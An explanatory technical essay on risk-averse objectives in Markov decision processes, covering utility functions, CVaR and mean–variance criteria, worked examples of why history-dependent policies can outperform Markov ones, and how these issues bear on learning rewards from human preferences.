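# Risk-averse objectives, history-dependent policies and learning from human preferences

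## Decision processes, risk measures and learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent takes a series of actions, collects numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Most of its theory deals with agents that maximise the average total reward. A risk-averse agent would give up some of that average to make a bad total less likely or less bad, so whether it should take a risky action now may depend on what has already happened in the episode. For example, suppose a gambler has just won either 6 or nothing, and can now take a sure 4 or toss a coin for 0 or 10. A risk-averse gambler could sensibly choose differently in the two cases, while one who maximises the average would toss the coin in both, because the toss yields 5 on average.

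The question matters more now that developers often learn the reward from people's judgments instead of writing it down. People turn down many gambles that are fair on average. A system trained on their judgments may not learn this aversion to risk, or may learn it but be unable to act on it.

### Decision processes and policies

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, build it from six ingredients: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a reward function R(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the transitions: the probabilities of the next state depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. An episode produces states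 s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with an action in each, and its return is

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 1, this is the sum of the rewards. The running return is the part that the agent has collected so far.

The history at a given step is everything that has happened in the episode so far. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) writes it as the past states and actions plus the current state, which is enough when the reward is a fixed function of state and action. If the reward is itself random, as in a draw that pays 0 or 6 and leads to the same state either way, the history must also include the rewards.

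A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A history-dependent policy may use the whole history. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the time step, though it may choose among actions at random. A stationary policy is a Markov policy that applies the same rule at every step. Since every Markov policy is also a history-dependent policy, allowing more memory can never lower the best attainable value, and the question is when it raises that value.

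For the expected return it does not. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz state the classical theorem for discounted processes without a final step: under mild continuity and compactness conditions, some stationary policy does as well as any policy whatever. The best expected return V(s) from state s onwards satisfies the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the next state, and nothing about the past appears in it. The reason is simple. Reward already in hand adds the same constant to the expected total of every available action, so it cannot change which action comes out on top. When the episode has a fixed length the number of steps left also matters, so the best rule may vary with the time step, but a Markov policy still suffices.

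### Ways of being averse to risk

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz introduce risk aversion with a choice between 50 for certain and a 5% chance of 1000. Both are worth 50 on average, and most people take the certain 50.

The oldest way to model this is a utility function u. The agent ranks lotteries by E[u(X)], where X is the return, and it is risk-averse when u is concave, meaning that each further unit of return adds less utility than the one before. The certainty equivalent, u⁻¹(E[u(X)]), is the sure return that the agent finds as good as the lottery. With a square-root utility, the 5% chance of 1000 has a certainty equivalent of only 2.5. Risk aversion can depend on how much the agent already has, and economists measure it at wealth x with the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −u″(x)/u′(x). For the square root, this equals 1/(2x), which shrinks as x grows, so the agent gambles more readily after a good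 start than after a bad one.

Exponential utility, u(x) = −exp(−λx) with λ > 0, removes that dependence, since its Arrow–Pratt coefficient is λ at every level of wealth. Its certainty equivalent is the entropic risk measure (some authors reverse the sign),

−(1/λ) ln E[exp(−λX)].

Adding a sure amount c to X adds c to this number, so the agent's ranking of two gambles does not depend on what it already holds. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz trace its use in decision processes to Howard and Matheson in 1972 and call it the most widely used criterion in the field, mainly because the mathematics is manageable. For small λ, the number is close to E[X] − (λ/2)Var(X).

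That approximation leads back to the mean minus a multiple κ of the variance, an older criterion familiar from Markowitz's work on finance in the 1950s. The criterion is easy to interpret, but Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, points out that improving every possible outcome can make the score worse, because the penalty for added variance may exceed the gain in the mean. For example, an even chance of 0 or 10 never returns less than a certain 0. But its mean is 5 and its variance 25, so for any κ above 0.2 its score is negative and the criterion favours the certain 0. A table of risk measures in *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) includes a version that fixes this with a quadratic utility that stays flat after its peak instead of turning down, so extra return never lowers a policy's score.

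Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, looks only at the bad end of the distribution. At level α it is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. Higher is better, and at α = 1 it is the ordinary mean. (In finance the same quantity usually appears as a loss, with the opposite sign.)

*Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows that a common shortcut for CVaR, averaging over all outcomes at or below the α-quantile, fails for discrete lotteries. For the even chance of 0 or 10, the quantile at α = 0.75 is 10, so the shortcut averages over everything and returns 5, the risk-neutral value. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, correct this by splitting the outcome that straddles the cut-off and counting only as much of it as fills the fraction α. The worst three quarters then consist of a half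 at 0 and a quarter at 10, and the average is (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 10)/0.75, or about 3.33. At α = 0.5 the worst half is all zeros, so the CVaR is 0.

An equivalent formula takes care of the splitting automatically. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, state it in the form

CVaR_α(X) = max over b of { b − E[(b − X)+]/α },

where (z)+ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. One can read b as a target: the agent gets credit for the target and pays a penalty of 1/α for each unit by which the return falls short of it. For the lottery on 0 or 10 and a target between 0 and 10, the expected shortfall is b/2, so the expression in braces equals b(1 − 1/(2α)). At α = 0.75 this is b/3. It rises until b reaches 10 and falls beyond that, which gives 3.33 again. At α = 0.5 every target from 0 to 10 gives 0.

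For a fixed b, the formula is the expectation of a concave function of the return, so maximising CVaR means solving an expected-utility problem for each b and keeping the best result. Other penalty functions are also possible. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call the general form, max over b of { b + E[u(X − b)] }, the optimised certainty equivalent. An exponential u gives the entropic risk measure, and the flattened quadratic gives the repaired mean–variance criterion.

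All these criteria assign a sure return its own value, so one can set them side by side in the same units:

| Criterion | Value of an even chance of 0 or 10 |
| --- | --- |
| Expected return | 5 |
| Exponential utility, λ = 0.1 (certainty equivalent) | 3.80 |
| Mean minus 0.05 × variance | 3.75 |
| CVaR at level 0.75 | 3.33 |
| Square-root utility (certainty equivalent) | 2.5 |
| CVaR at level 0.5 | 0 |

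If the choice is between the gamble and a sure 4, with nothing else at stake, an agent that maximises expected return gambles, while an agent using any of the other criteria in the table takes the 4.

In an episode of many steps, one must also choose when to apply the risk measure. A static risk measure is computed once, from the probability distribution of the whole return. With a nested risk measure, the agent applies a measure at every step to the value of what follows. This ensures time consistency, meaning that a plan judged best at the start is still judged best later. However, *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) notes that a nested measure need not describe the lower tail of the whole return.

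Under a static risk measure, a policy that uses the past can do better than one that ignores it. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) gives an example of a four-step process in which a policy that looks back one state attains a CVaR of 0.75, while every policy that ignores the past gets 0.5.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

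Everything so far assumes that someone has written down a reward. For many tasks nobody can do this well, but people can often tell good behaviour from bad when they see it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from such judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games, and ChatGPT made it widely known. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it as now one part of a language model's post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

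In the first of the pipeline's three steps, people compare pieces of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The contractors could also call a pair equal or decline to compare it. They judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. For language models, people compare whole responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors wrote sample answers, which the researchers used to train a starting model. The contractors also ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Ranking four responses yields 6 pairs, and ranking nine yields 36.

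Next, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Nearly always they use the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers item A to item B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))),

where R is the score that the reward model assigns. Put differently, the log-odds of preferring A equal R(A) − R(B). A lead of 1 means that people choose A about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 about 88%. The likelihood of the data is the product of these probabilities over all recorded choices, and training adjusts R to make it as large as possible. In practice this means minimising the sum of −ln P over the choices that people actually made.

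The likelihood depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score does not change it. The InstructGPT researchers shifted their scores so that the contractors' own sample answers averaged 0. What else can be learned from the comparisons, especially about attitudes to risk, depends on what people were shown when they chose. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people still make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

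The last step trains a policy to maximise the expected fitted reward. Christiano and colleagues ran standard reinforcement learning on the sum of predicted step rewards, and kept collecting comparisons as the policy improved. For InstructGPT an episode consists of one prompt and one response. The model receives a prompt x, writes a response y, collects the score r(x, y), and the episode ends. The core of the training objective is

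E[ r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ],

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the second term. That term charges the policy for drifting away from the starting model, which limits how far it can exploit errors in the reward model.

Risk aversion could be lost through any of four assumptions in this pipeline. One is that the reward is Markov, so that an episode's value is the sum of the scores for its individual steps. Christiano and colleagues make this assumption in their basic set-up, but their reward model for Atari takes the four preceding observations as input. They also mention that where the agent sees only part of the state, a recurrent network could score the entire sequence.

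The policy is usually Markov too. In Christiano and colleagues' basic set-up, it maps the current observation to an action without tracking the reward collected so far. A language model takes all the preceding text as input, which is a kind of history, but that text need not include the reward.

In preference learning, people compare completed behaviour, such as a clip, a response, or an episode in which every chance event has already been resolved. They do not usually choose between gambles whose outcomes are still open, although risk aversion shows most directly in such choices.

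The remaining assumption is that the policy should maximise an expectation. The Bradley–Terry fit does not require this, because it models choices between two finished episodes. Averaging the same scores over chance outcomes is an additional step. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a related mismatch, between fitting the reward to predict comparisons and using it to train an agent, may produce suboptimal policies. A method can drop some of the four assumptions and keep the rest. Ni and Lai, for instance, keep a reward that adds up over steps and ask people to compare complete episodes, but they replace the expected return with static CVaR and allow the policy to depend on history.

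## Why a risk-averse objective can need memory

In a two-step example small enough to solve by hand, the first step pays 0 or 6 with equal probability and leads to the same state either way. In that state, the agent chooses between a certain 4 and a gamble that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, and then the episode ends. There is no discounting, so the return is the sum of the two payments.

The state and time step are the same after either draw, so a Markov policy has to treat an agent holding 6 like an agent holding nothing. A history-dependent policy can choose differently in the two cases.

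### The two-step example in full

The agent has four deterministic policies. Always playing safe and always gambling are Markov, while the other two depend on the result of the first draw.

| Policy | Returns, with their probabilities | Mean | CVaR at 0.5 | Expected square root |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always safe | 4 (1/2), 10 (1/2) | 7 | 4 | 2.58 |
| Always gamble | 0, 6, 10, 16 (1/4 each) | 8 | 3 | 2.40 |
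| Gamble after 0, safe after 6 | 0 (1/4), 10 (3/4) | 7.5 | 5 | 2.37 |
| Safe after 0, gamble after 6 | 4 (1/2), 6 (1/4), 16 (1/4) | 7.5 | 4 | 2.61 |

If the agent gambles only after 0, a quarter of all episodes end at 0 and the rest of the worst half end at 10, so the CVaR is 5. If it always gambles, a quarter end at 0 and the rest of the worst half end at 6, so the CVaR is 3.

An agent that maximises the mean always gambles, gets 8, and has no use for the result of the draw. Memory helps under the other two objectives. The highest CVaR in the table is 5, against 4 for the better of the two Markov policies. The highest expected square root is 2.61, against 2.58. Squaring these expected utilities gives certainty equivalents of about 6.82 and 6.66, so remembering the draw is worth about 0.16 in units of return.

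A Markov policy could also randomise. Suppose it gambles with probability p whatever the draw. The return is then 0 with probability p/4, 4 with probability (1 − p)/2 and 6 with probability p/4. These probabilities add up to exactly one half, and every other outcome is at least 10, so these outcomes make up the whole of the worst half. The CVaR is

(0 × p/4 + 4 × (1 − p)/2 + 6 × p/4) / 0.5 = 4 − p.

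Gambling with any positive probability therefore lowers the CVaR, so 4 is still the highest CVaR a Markov policy can achieve. The expected square root also falls linearly, from 2.58 at p = 0 to 2.40 at p = 1.

A randomising Markov policy cannot have a higher CVaR or expected utility than the best deterministic Markov policy. Because an episode passes through each time step only once, randomising is equivalent to drawing a deterministic Markov policy before the episode starts. For a fixed target b, the value of b − E[(b − X)+]/α under this lottery is the average of its values under the deterministic policies. CVaR is the maximum of this expression over b. The same b applies to all the policies in the lottery, so the lottery's CVaR cannot exceed the average of their separate CVaRs. Its expected utility equals the average of their expected utilities.

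Randomising can help when risk is instead subject to a hard limit. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, consider a choice between two actions, one whose reward has mean 0 and variance 0 and one whose reward has mean 1 and variance 1. If the variance of the return may not exceed 0.5, a deterministic agent has to take the first action and earns nothing. An agent that takes the second action with probability 1/4, and the first otherwise, stays within the limit and earns 0.25 on average.

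### Why the two objectives use the past in opposite ways

Both agents are risk-averse, but the CVaR agent gambles only after a bad draw, while the square-root agent gambles only after a good one. They differ because they are most risk-averse at different levels of total return.

For CVaR, the best target b for a given policy is the α-quantile of its return, as Moghimi and Ku (2025) note in *Beyond CVaR*. For the policy that gambles only after 0, this is 10. At α = 0.5, the agent is then penalized by 2 for each unit by which it expects to fall short of 10.

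After a draw of 0, the agent gambles, because the safe 4 leaves a certain shortfall of 6, while the gamble leaves a shortfall of 10 or nothing, which is 5 on average. After a draw of 6, it plays safe, because the safe 4 brings it exactly to 10, while the gamble misses by 4 half the time. Each unit of return counts equally up to the target and not at all beyond it. An agent with no chance of passing the target therefore takes the option with the higher mean, and risk aversion arises only when the possible outcomes fall on both sides of the target.

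The same calculation shows that no policy can do better than 5. For a target b below 4, the value is b. Between 4 and 8, the best response to a draw of 0 is the safe 4, and the value stays at 4. Between 8 and 10, the gamble is the better response, and the value is b/2. The value reaches its maximum of 5 at b = 10 and falls for larger targets.

An agent with square-root utility is risk-averse at every level of wealth, but less so as its wealth grows. If it holds nothing, the gamble has a certainty equivalent of 2.5, which is less than the safe 4. If it holds 6, its expected utility from the gamble is the average of √6 and √16, or about 3.225. This is the square root of 10.40, so the gamble is worth 4.40 to the agent, more than the safe 4. The agent takes the safe 4 when its running return is below 2.25 and gambles when it is above.

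The policy with the highest CVaR leaves the agent with nothing in a quarter of episodes, whereas always playing safe never leaves it with less than 4. Someone who mainly wants to avoid ending up with nothing would find the CVaR-optimal policy reckless. But at level 0.5, reaching 10 in some of the worst episodes can outweigh a total loss in the others. So we can't infer from "risk-averse" alone how an agent should use its memory, or even whether a bad start should make it bolder or more careful.

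### Expected return depends only on frequencies

The Bellman equation implies that an agent maximising the mean can ignore the past. A second proof, based on how often the agent takes each action, also shows why the result fails for risk measures. *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes* (Derman and Strauch, 1966) shows that, in processes with finitely many states and actions, for any rule, however much of the past it uses, there is a rule using only the current state and the time step that gives each state-action pair the same probability at each step.

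The proof constructs the memoryless rule directly. Let π be the original rule, and look at all the episodes in which it is in state s at step t. In some fraction of them it takes action a. The memoryless rule takes action a in state s at step t with exactly that probability:

m_t(a | s) = P_π(a_t = a | s_t = s).

Both rules start in the same state, so their state-action probabilities agree at step 0. Suppose they agree at step t − 1. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the two rules have the same probability of being in each state at step t. Multiplying by m_t gives the same probability for each state-action pair at step t, and the argument repeats to the end of the episode. Derman and Strauch let rules depend on past states and actions. The argument also holds if rules depend on past rewards, as they must in the two-step example, because the next state still depends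 only on the current state and action.

The expected return needs nothing more than these probabilities. It equals

Σ over t, s, a of γᵗ P(s_t = s, a_t = a) R(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the average reward if the reward is random. Two rules with the same frequencies have the same expected return, so the best Markov policy does as well as the best policy of any kind.

Derman and Strauch considered a harder problem, in which the agent maximises one long-run average while keeping others within limits. Even there, a policy's performance and whether it meets the limits depend only on the frequencies. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, give the result for continuous states and actions under the name Derman–Strauch Lemma. They conclude that a Markov policy, which needs no memory but may have to randomise, is enough to minimise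 an expected total cost subject to limits on other expected total costs.

Memory becomes useful when the objective applies a nonlinear function, such as a square root, to the return of each episode before averaging. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) discuss an agent that collects two kinds of reward and wants the smaller of the two totals to be as large as possible. They suggest that its best choice may depend on how much of each kind it has already collected. That would be right if the agent cared about the smaller total within each episode, but their definition compares expected totals, which depend only on how often, on average, the agent takes each action in each state. In their example, each action earns one unit of one kind or the other. An agent that tosses a fair coin every time makes the two expected totals equal, and memory cannot improve on that.

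### What frequencies leave out

Matching the frequencies does not match the episodes. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, illustrate this with a process that has one state and two actions, one to continue and one to stop. Suppose a policy continues three times and then stops. Without discounting, a policy that continues with probability 3/4 at every step makes the same expected number of visits to each action, namely three continuations and one stop. Yet the first policy always produces episodes of the same length, while the second stops at once a quarter of the time and occasionally runs on for very long. If each continuation paid 1, both would earn 3 on average, the first with no variance and the second with a variance of 12. (Laroche and colleagues use "Markovian" for policies that cannot see the time step. Counting to three needs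 only a clock, so the first policy is Markov in the wider sense used here.)

In the two-step example, knowing the time step does not help, because the policies differ in which action follows which draw. The next table compares three policies that each gamble in half of all episodes.

| | Coin flip | Gamble only after 0 | Gamble only after 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of 0, then safe | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
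| Probability of 0, then gamble | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Probability of 6, then safe | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Probability of 6, then gamble | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Mean | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Expected square root | 2.49 | 2.37 | 2.61 |

Derman and Strauch's construction turns either of the other two policies into the coin flip, which is Markov. All three policies have the same frequencies and therefore the same mean, but the coin flip has a CVaR of 3.5, compared with 5 for gambling after 0. A risk measure on the whole return depends on the joint distribution of past rewards and present actions, and a Markov policy can't control that joint distribution when the state doesn't record past rewards.

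The variance shows the missing piece exactly, because

Var(return) = Var(first payment) + Var(second payment) + 2 Cov(first, second).

The variance of the first payment is 9, and the variance of the second is 12.75 under all three policies. The covariance between the payments is 0 for the coin flip, −1.5 if the agent gambles only after 0, and +1.5 if it gambles only after 6. The variance of the return is therefore 21.75, 18.75 and 24.75, respectively. The gamble has the higher average payment, so when the agent takes it only after 0, the second payment is higher on average after a low first payment, and the two partly offset each other.

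Suppose the objective is the mean minus 0.05 times the variance. Gambling only after 0 scores 7.5 − 0.05 × 18.75 = 6.5625. The best Markov policy is to always play safe, which scores 7 − 0.05 × 9 = 6.55. The policy with memory is again better, but by only 0.0125. In this example, memory helps only when the weight on the variance is between about 0.033 and 0.051. With a smaller weight it is best to always gamble, and with a larger one to always play safe.

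Mannor and Tsitsiklis use a similar two-step process to prove that memory can matter, with a much starker result. The agent can decline a first draw and end with 0, or accept it. The draw pays 0 or 1 and leads to the same state either way, where the agent chooses to collect 0 or 1 more. The goal is the highest mean return with zero variance. An agent that remembers the draw can collect 1 after drawing 0, and 0 after drawing 1, so it always ends with 1. A Markov policy that accepts the draw cannot remove the variance, even by randomising, because its second payment is uncorrelated with its first. It can therefore achieve zero variance only by declining the draw, which gives a return of 0.

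The winning policy in that proof turns down a free unit of reward after a good draw. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn more generally that an agent that penalises variance may seek losses after unexpectedly good results, to keep the total near its average. Throwing reward away like this never improves the score under CVaR or a concave utility that increases with the return. So if a policy does better under some objective by using memory, that is no evidence that the objective is sensible.

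Longer problems can also require memory. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that, over a fixed number of steps, a deterministic policy that tracks past rewards attains the best trade-off between mean and variance, and that a search limited to deterministic Markov policies can miss it. In long-run mean–variance problems, by contrast, the paper reports that deterministic Markov policies can be optimal. This fits the argument from frequencies if the long-run variance is taken over individual step rewards, since their spread depends only on how often each one occurs.

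### When a Markov policy is enough

A policy that maximises static CVaR does not always need memory. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, write only that such policies "may be history-dependent". In the two-step example, with the payments unchanged, memory raises the best attainable CVaR only when the level α lies between 5/12 and 11/12 (roughly 0.42 and 0.92). At lower levels, the quarter of episodes that end at 0 lowers CVaR so much that no policy beats the 4 that the agent can get by always playing safe. At higher levels, CVaR is so close to the mean that the agent should always gamble. Moghimi and Ku also mention work by Lim and Malik on a special setting where some Markov policy attains the best CVaR.

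For some objectives and some environments, one can rule out a need for memory in advance. The main case among objectives is exponential utility of the undiscounted return. Let w be the running return and Y the reward still to come. Then

−exp(−λ(w + Y)) = exp(−λw) × (−exp(−λY)).

The factor exp(−λw) is positive and the same for every action open to the agent, so it cannot change which action is best. In a longer episode the agent can apply this at every step. If U_t(s) is the best expected utility of the reward still to come from state s at step t, then

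U_t(s) = max over a of E[exp(−λr) U_{t+1}(s′)],

where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and U equals −1 once the episode is over. This is a Bellman equation with a product in place of a sum, and it contains nothing about the past. Mannor and Tsitsiklis attribute a modified Bellman equation of this kind to Chung and Sobel (1987).

With λ = 0.1, the certainty equivalent of the gamble is 3.80 at any level of wealth, so the agent takes the safe 4 after either draw. Always taking the safe 4 has a certainty equivalent of 6.56, compared with 6.48 for gambling only after 6, 6.43 for gambling only after 0, and 6.36 for always gambling. If λ is below about 0.082, the agent gambles after either draw. Treating the two draws differently is optimal only at the break-even value of λ, where the agent is indifferent between the gamble and the safe 4.

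Past reward can matter under CVaR, even though adding a sure amount to the return adds exactly that amount to the measure. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz list this property, which CVaR shares with all optimised certainty equivalents. It does not let the agent ignore the first payment, because that payment is not yet certain when the agent evaluates its plan for the whole episode. The payment is 0 in half of the episodes and 6 in the other half, and finding the worst half overall requires comparing episodes across the two groups. What the agent does after a 6 can therefore affect what it should do after a 0.

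Expected utility involves no such comparison. It is an average over the two groups, so the agent can maximise expected utility within each group separately. With a square-root utility, however, the best choice within each group depends on how much the agent holds. With an exponential utility it does not, because wealth cancels. The only other utility for which wealth never matters is linear, which amounts to maximising the mean, because only exponential and linear utilities have a constant Arrow–Pratt coefficient.

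With discounting, the past reward still factors out, but the remaining reward at step t is scaled by γᵗ, so the agent behaves as though its λ had shrunk to λγᵗ. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.8, it would refuse the gamble as its first decision but accept the same gamble one step later, when the effective coefficient is 0.08. The agent therefore needs to know the time step, but not how much reward it has earned. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes this as a loss of stationarity, because the function that the agent optimises changes at each step. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) instead looks for the best stationary policy in discounted problems, and so gives up any benefit of letting the policy depend on the time step.

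The simplest environment has no chance in it. If the starting state is fixed and each action has a certain reward and next state, a deterministic policy yields a single known return. All the risk measures considered here value a sure return at its own amount, so they agree on the policy with the highest return. The agent can follow that policy by tracking only the time step, because only one state is possible at each step. The fixed start matters because if chance chose among several starting states with different early rewards, and the paths then met in one state, the agent would face the same problem as in the two-step example.

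The state may already contain the missing information. Suppose the first draw led to different states for 0 and 6, with everything else unchanged. The policy that gambles after 0 and plays safe after 6, which reaches the CVaR of 5, would then be Markov. For static CVaR and for expected utility of the undiscounted return, a Markov policy is enough when the state and time step determine the running return.

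In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) study an agent that does not know the transition probabilities and has to infer them from what it has seen, so its state already includes the full history. They point out that maximising CVaR in this setting requires no memory beyond the state, although it may in an ordinary Markov decision process. Whether an agent needs extra memory therefore depends partly on how its designer defines the state, and the usual remedy is to add the running return to it.

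## What a risk-averse policy has to remember

In the two-step example, the agent has to remember only one draw. Full histories soon become unmanageable in longer episodes, since even with just two possible rewards per step, an episode of 100 steps has 2¹⁰⁰ possible reward sequences. For static CVaR, however, Bäuerle and Ott prove in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* that the agent needs only the current state and one number from the past, the amount it still has to collect to reach a target fixed at the start.

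### The remaining-target algorithm

The derivation starts from the formula for CVaR as the highest value of b − E[(b − X)+]/α over all targets b. Maximising over policies π as well gives

max over π of CVaR_α(X) = max over b of { b − (1/α) × min over π of E[(b − X)+] }.

The left side is a maximum over policies of a maximum over b, and the order of two maxima can always be swapped. In the inner problem, the agent then minimises its expected shortfall from a fixed b, and the outer problem is a search over the single number b.

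To solve the inner problem without discounting, the agent carries a remaining target c, which starts at b and falls by r whenever it collects a reward r. When the episode ends, the shortfall is c if c is positive and 0 otherwise. Let W_n(s, c) be the smallest expected shortfall that the agent can achieve from state s with n steps left. Then W_0(s, c) = (c)+ and

W_n(s, c) = min over a of E[W_{n−1}(s′, c − r)].

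One computes W_1 from W_0, W_2 from W_1, and so on back to the first step, noting the best action for each state and remaining target. This is an ordinary Bellman equation on an augmented state, the pair (s, c), so a Markov policy on the augmented state does as well as any policy that uses the whole history. (Bäuerle and Ott work with costs, so their agent tracks how much more cost it can incur before further cost counts. The algorithm is the same.)

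With b = 10 in the two-step example, the remaining target is 10 after a draw of 0 and 4 after a draw of 6. The gamble minimizes the expected shortfall in the first case, at 5, and the safe 4 minimizes it in the second, at 0. The average of the two is 2.5, so the CVaR is 10 − 2.5/0.5 = 5.

The level α plays no part in the inner problem. A single table of W, computed for all remaining targets, therefore contains an optimal policy for every level, and α only determines which target to start from. In the two-step example, three starting targets are enough:

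| Target b | Smallest expected shortfall | Value at α = 0.4 | at α = 0.5 | at α = 0.75 | at α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 5 | 6.67 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 8 | −4 | 0 | 5.33 | 8 |

The highest number in each column is the best attainable CVaR at that level. With a target of 4, the agent plays safe after a 0. With a target of 10, it gambles only after a 0, and with a target of 16, it gambles every time.

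The outer search can get stuck if it is local. At α = 0.5, for example, the value is flat between targets of 4 and 8, so a local search that starts at 6 finds no improvement nearby and may never reach 10. Bäuerle and Ott warn that such irregular shapes are normal. They also prove that the slope is bounded, so a fine enough grid of targets comes as close to the best value as one likes.

Bäuerle and Ott tried the algorithm on a casino game. A gambler starts with 5 units and plays five rounds, betting any whole number of the units she holds, and wins each round with probability 0.8. They computed policies for 12 risk levels and simulated each policy 100,000 times. At α = 0.877, the best policy is to stake everything in every round, which leaves her with 160 about a third of the time and with nothing otherwise. At α = 0.025, the best policy is never to bet, so she keeps her 5. The best policy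 at α = 0.508 has a CVaR of about 12.3, compared with 5 for never betting and 0 for staking everything.

### Other utilities and spectral measures

Optimising expected utility requires no outer search. The agent tracks its running return w, and the backward induction starts from u(w) at the end of the episode. Moghimi and Ku credit the version of this method for general continuous, increasing utilities to Bäuerle and Rieder (2014). The optimised certainty equivalents that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use as a common framework do require the outer search over b.

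Spectral risk measures are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. They suit a designer who worries about bad outcomes but doesn't want to ignore the good ones. Suppose the objective in the two-step example is half the CVaR at 0.5 plus half the mean. With the CVaR target fixed at 10, the agent maximises the expectation of

h(x) = ½ [10 − 2(10 − x)+] + ½ x,

where x is the return. After a draw of 0, the safe 4 is worth h(4) = 1, while the gamble is worth the average of h(0) = −5 and h(10) = 10, which is 2.5. After a draw of 6, the safe 4 is worth h(10) = 10, and the gamble is worth the average of h(6) = 4 and h(16) = 13, or 8.5. The agent again gambles only after a 0, for a score of 6.25. Always playing safe and always gambling both score 5.5.

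The running return is all the agent has to remember about past rewards, however many levels the objective combines. But each level has its own target, so adding levels makes the outer search harder. A continuous range of levels requires searching over a whole function h instead of a single number. Moghimi and Ku report that Bäuerle and Glauner (2021) approximate this function with straight-line pieces and use a general-purpose global optimiser.

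### What discounting adds

With a discount factor γ, reward that arrives later counts for less, so the agent has to express the remaining target in the money of the next step. If Y is the discounted reward from the next step onwards, the shortfall is

(c − r − γY)+ = γ × ((c − r)/γ − Y)+.

The new remaining target is therefore (c − r)/γ. For example, with γ = 0.8, a target of 10 and a first reward of 6, it is 5, because 5 at the second step is worth 4 at the start. For discounted problems with no final step, the Bellman equation becomes

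W(s, c) = γ × min over a of E[W(s′, (c − r)/γ)].

Bäuerle and Ott show that for bounded rewards and under mild regularity conditions, a stationary policy on the augmented state solves the inner problem, so the agent doesn't need to know the time step.

This works because multiplying both the target and the return by γ multiplies the shortfall by γ. Most utility functions don't scale this way, so to evaluate u(w + γᵗY) the agent generally needs both w and γᵗ, the two quantities in Bäuerle and Rieder's augmented state. With exponential utility, the agent needs only γᵗ, because w cancels. Its effective risk aversion is λγᵗ, which keeps shrinking, so over a long enough episode the agent becomes almost risk-neutral, however cautious it was at the start.

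The table lists what the agent must track besides the state. In an episode of fixed length, the agent also needs to track the number of steps left.

| Objective | Without discounting | With discounting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected return | Nothing | Nothing |
| Exponential utility | Nothing | Time step |
| Static CVaR | Remaining target | Rescaled remaining target |
| General utility or spectral measure | Running return | Running return and discount factor so far |

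A policy doesn't have to remember the time step if we drop the discount factor and let episodes end at random. In *Risk-averse Total-reward Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Hau and colleagues show that stationary policies are then optimal for the entropic risk measure, and they give a learning algorithm that doesn't need the transition probabilities.

Discounting by γ is equivalent to ending the episode with probability 1 − γ after each step if the agent maximises expected return, but not if it is risk-averse. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.5 and no final step, its return is exactly 2. If rewards are instead undiscounted and the episode ends with probability 0.5 after each step, the mean return is still 2, but the variance is also 2. The undiscounted version therefore adds a risk that the agent will try to avoid. It can even make the problem ill-defined, because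 if the reward is −1 at every step, the expected exponential utility is minus infinity for any λ of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Su and colleagues have to assume that such cases do not arise.

Their result also covers entropic value at risk, or EVaR, a static measure that, like CVaR, has a level α. One can write it as

EVaR_α(X) = max over λ > 0 of { −(1/λ) ln E[exp(−λX)] + (ln α)/λ }.

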